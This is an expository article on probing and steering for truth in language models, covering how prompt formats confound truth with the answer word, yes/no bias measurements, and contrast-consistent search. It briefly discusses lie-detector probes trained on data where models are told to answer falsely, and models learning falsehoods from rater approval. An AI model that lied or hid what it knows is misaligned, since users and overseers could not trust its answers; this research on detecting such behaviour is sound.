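# How Prompt Format Affects Probing and Steering for Truth in Language Models

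## What truth probes and steering measure, and where the answer format enters

A large language model takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word-piece that might come next. It computes many thousands of intermediate numbers along the way, and some researchers search these for a record of whether a statement is true. They mainly use two tools. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that predicts "true" or "false" from the model's internal numbers. Steering alters those numbers while the model runs, to test whether its answers change. Both tools need an input text, which might be a bare sentence or a question that asks for "yes" or "no". This format can tie the truth of a statement to the word the model is about to output. When it does, a good probe score or a flipped answer could come from numbers that track the statement's truth or from numbers that track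 the upcoming word.

### Activations, layers and tokens

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through many layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that in each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. Information never moves from later tokens to earlier ones, so in "New Orleans is in", only the vector at "in" can contain information from all four words. The model's prediction of what comes next, ideally "Louisiana", depends only on the last token's vector at the last layer.

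An activation is the vector at one token and one layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that several of these studies use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A ten-token sentence therefore gives 320 activations, and researchers looking for truth in them have to pick a layer and a token. They usually pick the last token, because only its activations can depend on the whole sentence.

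### How a probe works

A linear probe gives each number in the activation a weight, multiplies, and adds up the products. With h for the activation and w for the list of weights, the sum is the dot product w·h. A logistic probe then squeezes the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w·h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives p = 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12. To train the probe, a researcher runs many labelled statements through the model, stores the activations, and adjusts w, but not the model, until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use this method in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, after subtracting the average activation from every h, and call w the layer's truth direction. Training only fits w to the labels, so w could instead track another property that coincides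 with truth in the training statements.

A simpler way to get a direction is to take the average activation over the true statements and subtract the average over the false ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) prefers this difference in means to logistic regression. Suppose that a model represents truth along one direction and another feature along a second direction that is not perpendicular to the first. Logistic regression looks for the best boundary between the two classes, so it tilts w away from the truth direction to avoid interference from the other feature. The difference in means still points along the truth direction, provided that the other feature varies independently of truth in the data. If the other feature is correlated with truth, the difference also includes that feature's direction.

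Probes are usually scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives about 0.5. A value near 0 means the ranking is nearly perfect but reversed. Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that reversing a probe with an AUROC of *a* gives 1 − *a*. A very low score is therefore not evidence that the information is gone.

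The cosine similarity of two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so 0.3 is a real overlap even though the vectors are more than 70 degrees apart. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studies response modes rather than truth, fitted a difference in means separately on two halves of its data. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.29 for directions from a regularised regression and 0.01 for a random control.

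### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation h, giving h + αv, and the model continues its computation from the altered vector. Directional ablation removes the component of h along v, which gives h − v(v·h) when v has length 1.

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the component of h along v is v·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = 3 adds 3v and gives (3.8, 3.4), whose component along v is 5. Ablation subtracts 2v and gives (0.8, −0.6), whose component along v is 0. Neither operation changes the part of h perpendicular to v.

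The formulas don't specify where to apply them, and papers differ. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) add their vector at every token in one layer, but ablate at every token in every layer, so that no component along v remains. Marks and Tegmark intervene only on a few activations around the end of the statement. They also scale the direction so that, according to the probe, adding it once turns the average false statement into the average true one. Ablation is harder to interpret than addition. Yu and colleagues expect it to turn a correct "Yes" into a "No", but a component of zero could just as well stand for no information about truth as for falsehood. If it stands for no information, the model would probably guess or give its default answer.

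### Four ways to put a fact to a model

| Format | Example | Token that the probe reads |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | The city of Paris is in France. | the full stop |
| Yes/no question | Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer: | the final colon, or a "Yes" or "No" placed after it |
| True/false question | Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE? The city of Paris is in France. Answer: | the final colon |
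| Multiple choice | Which country is Paris in? A: Germany. B: France. Answer: | the final colon |

The wording of the first three examples comes from Poulis and colleagues. Marks and Tegmark looked for truth at the full stop because of the results of an experiment. They gave models a prompt ending in "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and swapped in activations, one at a time, from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Three groups of swaps moved the model towards "TRUE". The first was at the city's name, and the second was at the statement's last word and full stop. The activations in the third group directly encoded the coming answer, since converting them straight into words gave "true", "True" and "TRUE" as the top candidates. Marks and Tegmark preferred the full stop to the last word because activations on the last word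 sometimes grouped by the word itself, with every statement that ends in "China" in one cluster.

The answer format affects what a probe can read. A bare statement has no answer pending at its full stop, but when a prompt ends with "Answer:", the next token is the answer, so the activation at the colon has to encode the coming word in some form. A probe at that position may separate true from false statements perfectly by reading "Yes" and "No" before the model outputs them. Multiple choice replaces these loaded words with letters but does not remove the problem. Jayabahu uses a related format, in which a code assigns one letter to each of two possible values, and reads the activation at the last token of the prompt. Each trial draws a new pair of letters and a new assignment, so no letter stands for the same value throughout.

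Some probes read the model's activation on the answer word. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the model a question such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" with "Yes" already filled in, then again with "No", and read the activation on that word each time. They balance the questions so that "Yes" is right as often as "No", which stops a probe from succeeding on the word alone. *Did you lie?* (2026) also reads the activation on the answer token, but the answer is to a follow-up question about the model's previous message. Both designs label an answer rather than a statement, so when "No" is the factual answer, the probe should score it as factual.

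### One fact, five labels

The table below shows several prompts about the fact that Paris is in France. The "true answer" is the correct reply to the question as worded. The "prescribed answer" is the reply the task requires, and the last column gives the token that expresses it.

| Prompt | Truth of the statement | Polarity | True answer | Prescribed answer | Answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
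| Paris is in France. Is this true? | true | affirmative | yes | yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Germany. Is this true? | false | affirmative | no | no | No |
| Paris is in France. Is this false? | true | affirmative | no | no | No |
| Paris is not in France. Is this true? | false | negated | no | no | No |
| Paris is not in Germany. Is this true? | true | negated | yes | yes | Yes |
| Paris is in France. Is this true? Give the wrong answer. | true | affirmative | yes | no | No |
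| Paris is in France. Is this true? Reply K for yes, L for no. | true | affirmative | yes | yes | K |

In the first two rows, everything that varies changes together: whether the statement is true, whether the true answer is "yes", whether the prescribed answer is "yes", and whether the token is "Yes". Labels on such prompts mark all four at once, so a researcher who trains a probe on them cannot separate the four by adding more data of the same kind. Jayabahu calls such labels aliased.

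A little algebra shows what it takes to separate them. Let f be +1 if the city is in the named country and −1 if it is not. Let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, q be +1 for "Is this true?" and −1 for "Is this false?", and r be +1 for an honest task and −1 for an instruction to lie. Then, with +1 for "true" or "yes":

- truth of the statement = f·p
- true answer = f·p·q
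- prescribed answer = f·p·q·r

If p, q and r are always +1, every line reduces to f. Each separation requires varying its own sign, and varying two signs together can cancel the effect. For example, a model asked whether "Paris is in France" is false and told to lie should reply "Yes", so truth and answer word agree again.

Asking "Is this false?" reverses q, so the correct reply is "no" when the statement is true and "yes" when it is false. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that a question like "Is it not correct that...?" can nudge a model into agreeing with the questioner, so it uses "Is it true that" and "Is it false that" as a more neutral contrast.

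Negating a statement leaves truth tied to the answer word, because a true negated statement still gets "Yes" under "Is this true?". But it separates truth from f, the bare association between Paris and France, and from how probable the text is. For LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of affirmative city statements correlated with the probability of the text at 0.85. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" remains the most likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in".

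An instruction to lie reverses r. Marks and Tegmark exclude this case from their notion of truth. If a model is told to answer incorrectly and says Paris is in Egypt, it has followed the instruction, but the statement is still false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the same reversal to build training data, pairing yes/no questions with an instruction to always give the factually wrong answer. The table has no column for what the model actually outputs. Models do not always follow instructions, so Jayabahu records the actual answer as a separate label.

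### What a probe reads and what an intervention changes

For any experiment of this kind, we therefore need to know which of these labels the probe detects and, when an intervention changes the answer, which of them it has changed.

A high AUROC shows that a linear classifier can recover a label from the activations, but some papers conclude more than that. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a probe that classified statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and infers that the model determines the truth of a statement in its early to middle layers, even when its eventual answer is wrong. That may be right, but a probe could reach the same accuracy by detecting a property that closely correlates with truth. Researchers can only label statements that nobody disputes, and Herrmann and Levinstein observe that for those statements, "true" coincides with "easy to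 verify online" and "accepted by most Westerners". *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) defines the truth that models encode as only consistency with the majority of the training examples.

This problem is worse for interventions, because experimenters usually measure their effect by counting answer words. Yu and colleagues ask for "Yes" or "No" to each statement, and search for vectors that produce "Yes" when added on false statements and "No" when ablated on true ones. A vector could pass this test by making the model treat "Paris is in Germany" as true, by changing only its verdict on the statement, or by making "Yes" more likely whatever the question. Asking "Is this false?" would expose a vector that only makes "Yes" more likely, because a model that now treats the statement as true should move towards "No". Yes/no bias, a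 tendency to give one answer more often than the facts warrant, further complicates the count. A direction that classifies statements well also may not be the best one for steering. Marks and Tegmark found that directions from logistic regression and from difference in means classified statements about equally well, but the difference-in-means directions usually changed the model's verdict more.

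### What "belief" means here

Researchers often say that an intervention changed what a model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions that an internal representation should meet before it is very useful to call it a belief. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** what the probe decodes is mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
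- **Coherence:** the decoded values fit together logically and survive rewording. A high value for "Paris is in France" should bring a low one for "Paris is not in France", and the method should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- **Uniformity:** one method of decoding works across subjects. A direction that means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers fails.
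- **Use:** the model relies on the representation, in the role that a belief would play, when it produces its output.

In their example of use, a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, then asks the model what to take out in the rain, which is not a yes-or-no question. If the model now recommends a newspaper over an umbrella, that is evidence that the representation functioned as a belief.

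Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. Sceptics such as Murray Shanahan have argued that a bare language model knows nothing, because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal does not settle how the system reaches it, and that tracking truth may be a good way to predict text. But they allow that perhaps no representation in current models meets their four conditions for belief, in which case they would see little point in using the word. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) test models against the same conditions and favour the view that models have beliefs, at least on philosophical accounts that define a belief by the role it plays.

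## How often models say yes or no whatever the facts

People tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, a tendency that psychologists call acquiescence and that survey researchers knew about long before language models existed. For example, "Is the weather good?" can get a different result from "Is the weather good or bad?" (Braun, 2025, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*). One estimate of the effect's size is around 10%. The usual explanation is that respondents don't like to contradict the person asking. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, raise a second possibility, that people default to "yes" because they have heard it more often than "no". Language models have no interviewer to please, but they do learn from text, so on the second explanation they should lean towards "yes" too. Studies of models without probing or steering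 have found leans in both directions.

### Separating the lean from the knowledge

A model that says "yes" to most questions may be biased, or most of the statements may be true. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two with a pair of rates. The hit rate H is the share of true statements that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of false statements that get one. The theory supposes that each statement gives the answerer some amount of evidence for its truth. Evidence for true statements follows one bell curve, evidence for false statements follows another of the same width, and the answerer says "yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe the answerer:

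- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area below it, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and z(0.4) ≈ −0.25. The distance between the two curves, d′, measures how well the answerer tells true from false. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the curves. When c is negative, the threshold is below the midpoint and the answerer leans towards "yes".

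Suppose a model says "yes" to 90 of 100 true statements and to 40 of 100 false ones. It is right on 90 + 60 = 150 of the 200, so its accuracy is 75%. Its d′ is 1.28 + 0.25 ≈ 1.53, and its c is −½(1.28 − 0.25) ≈ −0.51. Another model that says "yes" to 75 of the true statements and 25 of the false ones also has an accuracy of 75%. Its d′ is 1.35, so it discriminates a little worse, and its c is 0, so it doesn't lean toward either answer.

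Moving the first model's threshold to the midpoint would raise its accuracy only to about 78%. The lean has a much larger effect on which statements the model gets wrong, since 40 of its 50 errors are on false statements.

Bhatt and Ivanova use a simpler index. They subtract the number of "no" answers from the number of "yes" answers and divide by the number of questions. On a set with equal numbers of true and false statements, the index ranges from −1 to +1, and the first model scores (130 − 70)/200 = 0.30. The index depends on the model's knowledge as well as its tendency to say yes or no, because a model that gets every answer right scores 0 wherever its threshold lies.

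### Legal questions in three languages

Braun asked five models 7,595 questions about legal texts, wording each question in five ways. The questions came from seven tasks in English, one in German and one in Polish. The neutral wording offers two labels, as in "What type of sentence is this? Just answer 'Definition' or 'Other'." A yes/no wording asks "Is the sentence defining a term?", and the other three ask "Do you agree...?", "Don't you agree...?" and "Do you disagree...?". Five models answered in generated text: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-2-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o.

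In English, models answered "no" under the yes/no wording between 31% and 203% more often than they chose the second label under the neutral wording. Braun concludes that models favour "no" in English. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. In Polish, for example, Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" 29% less often, while Gemma did so more than six times as often.

Braun's published counts also allow a signal detection analysis. The table pools about 3,400 questions from the seven English tasks, and "yes" is the correct answer to roughly half of them. Under the neutral wording, a negative c means a lean towards the first label. The last column combines the "agree" and "disagree" wordings.

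| Model | d′, neutral | d′, yes/no | c, neutral | c, yes/no | Share of "no" over agree + disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.28 | 1.26 | −1.30 | −0.29 | 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.61 | 1.83 | −0.87 | +0.43 | 40% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.24 | 1.79 | −1.40 | −0.80 | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.99 | 2.09 | −0.10 | +0.54 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 1.01 | 2.00 | −0.37 | +0.53 | 51% |

The criterion rises in all five models, which agrees with Braun's finding of a shift towards "no". But the neutral wording used as the baseline already leans towards the first label, and two models still answer "yes" too often after the shift. For Llama-3.1-8B, almost nothing changes except the criterion. GPT-4o's d′ doubles, so the wording also changes how well it appears to distinguish true from false.

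Most of the shift comes from one task, deciding whether a contract clause caps liability. Its neutral labels are "Cap" and "Uncapped". Half of the 1,246 clauses have a cap, but Mistral answered "Cap" every time and GPT-4o did so 1,226 times. This may be because "Uncapped" is an odd label for a clause that merely doesn't mention a cap. When the question was "Does the clause specify a cap...?", Mistral answered "yes" only 233 times and GPT-4o only 214 times. Without this task, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o would have shifted towards "yes" under the yes/no wording.

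The "disagree" wording matters most for the claim that models favour the word "no" whatever it means. Braun reports that "no" became more common with this wording too, for all but one model. But Braun compares these "no" answers with second-label answers under the neutral wording, although answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this is a definition?" amounts to choosing the first label. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first label 2,915 times under the neutral wording and said "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,390 times.

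A fairer test pairs the "agree" and "disagree" questions about the same text. A consistent model says "no" to exactly one question in each pair, so 50% of its answers should be "no". Four of the five models say "no" between 35% and 40% of the time, so they lean towards "yes", and GPT-4o is close to even. Llama-3.3-70B said "yes" to "Do you agree?" for 661 of 691 definitions and to "Do you disagree?" for 681. Some of its "yes" answers to "Do you disagree?" may have meant "yes, it is a definition", so the wording could account for part of the effect.

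The German task shows why raw counts mislead. The model has to judge whether a clause is void, and only 37 of the 755 clauses are, so Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 43% to 92% when it started answering "no" almost every time.

### Sixteen open models and a correction

Bhatt and Ivanova built two sets of yes-or-no questions in which "yes" is correct exactly half the time. The first has 2,100 questions about the properties of things, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" and the same question about a trolley. The second has 2,056 items that each give a sentence of context before the question, such as "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?" The researchers tested 16 models from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo), with two sizes per family, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions.

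The researchers took each answer from the model's next-token probabilities instead of having the model generate text. For each question, they added the probabilities of "Yes" with and without a leading space, did the same for "No", and counted the larger total as the answer. They ran every question once on its own and once after a line of instruction and two solved examples, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No".

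All the models in a family leaned towards the same answer on a given question set and prompt, but that answer changed between conditions. With no examples in the prompt, all four families leaned towards "yes" on the property questions, and three switched to "no" on the questions with context. Adding two solved examples reduced the lean in every family except MPT, whose slight lean towards "yes" on the property questions became a lean towards "no". On average, instruction-tuned models leaned less than their base versions.

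The study tested two corrections that adjust the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" before comparing them. The generic correction subtracts the log-probability the model gives each word right after the marker that begins a text, with no question. This follows earlier work on calibration, which *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* also recommends for yes/no answers. The generic correction worked badly here. On the context questions with solved examples, it reversed the average lean and made it slightly larger, and on the bare property questions, it cut accuracy by 13% of its original value.

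The specific correction estimates the lean from the questions themselves, as the average gap between log p(yes) and log p(no) over 80% of them, then removes that gap from the remaining 20%. If "yes" averages −1 and "no" averages −3, the gap is 2, so the correction subtracts 1 from every "yes" score and adds 1 to every "no" score. (The paper gives the opposite signs, which would double the gap, but its results only make sense with the signs used here.) The correction removed between 91% and 106% of the average lean, with figures above 100% meaning it slightly overshot. Accuracy rose by 1% to 7% of its original value.

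In signal detection terms, the specific correction moves the threshold without changing the ranking of the questions. The gain in accuracy therefore came from knowledge the model already had, which its lean toward one answer had masked. The method needs no answer key, but it needs a set of questions for which "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. On the German clauses, where 95% of the answers should be "no", forcing the averages to match would create a bias.

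### Is it the word, the position or the verdict?

When a prompt ends "Answer yes or no" and the model says "no", it has given a negative verdict, used the word "no" and picked the last option listed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these three effects using 1.35 million calls to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much reasoning the model does before it answers. The questions concern 20 moral dilemmas, 18 of them in the main analysis. Because the questions have no correct answers, Huang compares answers to opposite questions instead of calculating hit and false-alarm rates.

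Each dilemma comes with two questions, "Do you APPROVE [the action]?" and "Do you OPPOSE [the action]?" p₊ is the chance that the model says "yes" to the first, and p₋ is the chance that it says "no" to the second. Both answers favour the action, so the two chances are equal for a consistent model. The difference b = p₊ − p₋ measures the model's bias towards "yes", and z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 measures its stance on the action. This z is unrelated to the z above. If a model says it approves of the action 80% of the time and says it opposes the action 60% of the time, then p₊ = 0.8, p₋ = 0.4, b = 0.4 and z = 0.2.

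Repeating the pair with "no or yes" in place of "yes or no" separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position. Half the sum of the two b values is the word effect, because the position effect changes sign with the order and cancels. Half the difference is the position effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had b = −0.91 when "yes" came first, made up of −0.70 from a bias toward the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias toward the option printed last. These values imply b = −0.49 when "no" comes first.

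At this point, the word "yes" still always goes with the affirmative verdict. To separate the two, the prompts replace the words with letters ("'A' for yes or 'B' for no") and independently vary the letters, their meanings and their order. The remaining preference is for the affirmative verdict itself, whether the question asks about approving or opposing.

| Model | b with "yes" first | Word | Position | Affirmative verdict, letters A/B |
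|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models strongly favored the word "no" and the last option, but showed no detectable preference between verdicts. Luna looked nearly unbiased in the yes/no format, but in the letter format it had the strongest preference for the affirmative of all the configurations.

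The Sonnet 4.5 finding is based on incomplete data, since the model often failed to give a usable answer and only 43% of its planned yes/no comparisons were complete. Luna's +0.42 came from flipping the question by swapping a single verb. When Huang instead rewrote the whole question around the opposite course of action, the figure fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, with intervals that included zero.

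Reasoning before answering reduced the large surface effects. It brought Sonnet 4.5's b about 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the effect of position from −0.13 to −0.02, but the effect of the word remained. Luna's b stayed around −0.08 at every level of reasoning, while its preference for the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.22. The yes/no answers alone would not have shown that drop.

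The pull also depends on how undecided the model is. Huang had the models rate both courses of action on numerical scales, took the difference as the stance θ, and fitted

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where σ is the same squashing function as in a logistic probe, m is the strength of the pull and s is how gradually the answer changes with the stance. With m = s = 0.2, a model at θ = 0 gives p₊ = 0.73 and p₋ = 0.27, a difference of 0.46. At θ = 0.8 the two values are 0.99 and 0.95, and the difference almost disappears. The fit assumes that the pull is equally strong at every θ, and the data followed this pattern: pairs of answers split near the tie and agreed where the model had a firm view. A set of easy questions can therefore make a strongly biased model look clean.

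### Why the studies disagree about the direction

The three studies have no model in common, so we can't tell from them how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the methods. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* compares models on one task and finds that some lean strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no". Still, at least four differences in method could change the size or direction of a reported lean.

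- **The baseline.** Braun measures change from a two-label question, Bhatt and Ivanova measure distance from an even split, and Huang compares opposite questions. Llama-3.1-8B leans towards "no" by the first standard and towards "yes" by the other two.
- **The questions.** Bhatt and Ivanova changed from property questions to questions with context and saw three of four families reverse. Hard questions also leave more room for a lean than easy ones.
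- **The order of the options.** Braun's yes/no prompts always print "Yes" before "No", so a preference for the last option would look like a preference for "no". The bare questions in Bhatt and Ivanova's study print no options at all. Huang found that position effects differ between models: in the yes/no format both Gemini models favoured the first option, while every sizable effect in a Claude model favoured the last.
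- **The scoring.** Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45 on every question. Counting the likelier word gives 100% "yes" and an index of +1. Sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities, as Braun and Huang did, gives about 55% "yes" and an index of +0.1. Comparing token probabilities also forces a choice out of a base model that might have written neither word.

The results don't show that language models in general are biased toward yes or toward no. A model's bias in one format poorly predicts its bias in another, so a study that relies on yes/no answers needs to measure the bias with its own prompts.

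### Using the answers as beliefs or as labels

Many studies take a model's "yes" as a sign that it believes the statement, but how reliable that sign is depends on the model's threshold for saying "yes". For the model in the worked example, 90 of 130 "yes" answers are correct (69%), compared with 60 of 70 "no" answers (86%). If a probe disagrees with such a model about a false statement, the model's answer may reflect its lean towards "yes", and the probe may be right. The baseline of any steering experiment also has to account for this lean, since an intervention can itself make "yes" more likely.

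Huang's results give some evidence that the lean toward yes or no can be kept out of the measurement. When models stated their decisions in free text and another model classified them, the resulting stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with the numerical ratings and correlated just as closely with the averaged answers to opposite questions. In 97.5% of the free-text responses, the model committed to one course of action instead of hedging. Huang did not test whether the three methods would agree as well on disputed or little-known facts, since all of the dilemmas were familiar and none had a correct answer.

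Using the answers as training labels for a probe causes a different problem. Take a token at which the coming answer is already visible in the activation. Let **t** be the difference that truth makes to the activation and **a** the difference between an upcoming "yes" and an upcoming "no", and suppose the two simply add. In the worked example, 69% of the statements answered "yes" are true, against 14% of those answered "no". The difference in means between the two groups is then

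0.55**t** + **a**

so the direction contains more of the answer than of the truth. Labels based on the facts give **t** + 0.5**a**, because 90% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones get a "yes". That is better, but half of the answer component is still there.

Correcting the yes/no bias doesn't remove the answer component. With the threshold at the midpoint, the model would say "yes" to 78% of the true statements and 22% of the false ones, and the factual labels would give **t** + 0.56**a**. The answer component arises because the model is right more often than not, so it is larger in more accurate models. Asking about every statement twice, with "Is this true?" and "Is this false?", removes it if the model is equally accurate and has the same yes/no bias under both questions. True and false statements then each get a "yes" 65% of the time, and the factual labels give only **t**.

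## Contrast-consistent search: a truth probe built from yes and no answers

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to train a truth probe without labels. A probe trained on a model's own answers partly learns to predict those answers, and labeling by fact requires someone who knows the facts. The method was meant for questions that people can't check. If human raters miss certain falsehoods, training a model on their approval can teach it to produce those falsehoods, and probe labels from the same raters would contain the same mistakes. CCS replaces the labels with a logical rule. "Yes" and "no" can't both be the correct answer to a clear question, so a probe that detects truth should give the two answers opposite scores. Critics soon showed that a probe can follow this rule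 while detecting something other than truth.

### Building the probe

In CCS, the researcher first writes each question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts, x+ and x−, form a contrast pair. One is true and the other is false, but the method uses no labels showing which. The researcher runs the model on both texts and stores the activation at the last token of each, which here is the answer word.

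The most obvious difference between the two activations has nothing to do with cats, since one comes from "Yes" and the other from "No". Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the two sets separately. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. (They also rescale both sets, which matters less.)

They then fit a linear probe that gives each text a probability p of being true, and adjust its weights to make this loss as small as possible on average:

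loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, confidence, is needed because a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything is perfectly consistent. The table shows the loss for one pair under five possible probes.

| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
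| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To answer the question, CCS averages p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). The first row gives ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, which means "yes". The second row has the same loss but gives 0.15, which means "no". Because the loss doesn't distinguish a truth probe from a falsehood probe, Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy. They also suggest a way to determine which group is the true one without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so the claim that both are true is also false. The group where the probe puts that claim should be the false one.

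Normalisation is necessary because, without it, a probe could give 0.99 to every text that ends in "Yes" and 0.01 to every text that ends in "No". Its loss would be only 0.0001, even though its outputs would not depend on the question.

### The first results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and reading comprehension, all rewritten as questions with two possible answers. They left one model out of the averages because its training had covered nine of the ten datasets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after a calibration that made the two answers equally common. A logistic probe with access to the correct labels reached 83.7%. Rewording the prompts also changed the accuracy of CCS less than that of the calibrated answers, with standard deviations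 of 3.2 and 6.1 percentage points. CCS accuracy varied widely between models, reaching 82.1% on UnifiedQA, which was specially trained to answer questions, but only 61.7% on GPT-J, an ordinary next-token predictor.

In one experiment, CCS stayed accurate when a misleading prefix made a model's own answers less accurate. The researchers put a series of absurd answers before each question, for example that telescopes work by sending out beams from the eye. The calibrated accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This might suggest that CCS can find truth that a model isn't outputting, but a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may simply have been due to the unusual text. The result also depended on which activations CCS used. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the question, and a decoder, which writes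 the answer. CCS stayed accurate on the encoder's activations, but on the decoder's it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the answers themselves.

Better evidence comes from a test with DeBERTa, a model that fills in missing words. The prompt stated the sentiment before the review ("The following movie review expresses a [label] sentiment"), so the last token was no longer the answer word and the probe couldn't be relying on that word being there. CCS still reached 93.7%, compared with 71.6% for a method that used the model's output.

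Principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method that finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, did almost as well. It reached 70.1% when applied to the differences between the two normalised activations in each pair, without using the CCS loss. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature of the activations, but it could equally mean that the method finds whatever feature is most prominent.

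### What normalisation leaves behind

Let s be +1 when a text ends in "Yes" and −1 when it ends in "No", and let c be +1 when the correct answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". The text is true when s and c match, so truth in this format is the product s·c, which combines the answer word with a property of the question.

Suppose someone adds "banana" to half the questions and "shed" to the other half, with d = +1 for "banana" and −1 for "shed". The activations could then track at least four things.

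| Feature | Value after "Yes" | Value after "No" | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer word, s | +1 | −1 | Constant within each set, so normalisation removes it |
| Random word, d | d | d | Survives, but gives both texts the same score and a high loss |
| Truth, s·c | c | −c | Survives with a low loss |
| Answer word combined with random word, s·d | d | −d | Survives with a low loss |

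The last two rows have the same form, so the loss cannot distinguish between them. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) derives this result. It also cites earlier evidence that models represent combined features like the one that is positive for "Yes" with "banana" and for "No" with "shed", even when the features being combined are unrelated.

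Normalisation can also remove part of the truth signal. If the correct answer is "yes" for nine out of ten questions, c averages 0.8. Subtracting that average leaves 0.2 for the "yes" questions and −1.8 for the rest. The truth feature then has a variance of 0.36, compared with 1 in a balanced set. Burns and colleagues balanced all their datasets. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the method may not be truly unsupervised, because balancing a dataset requires knowing the answers.

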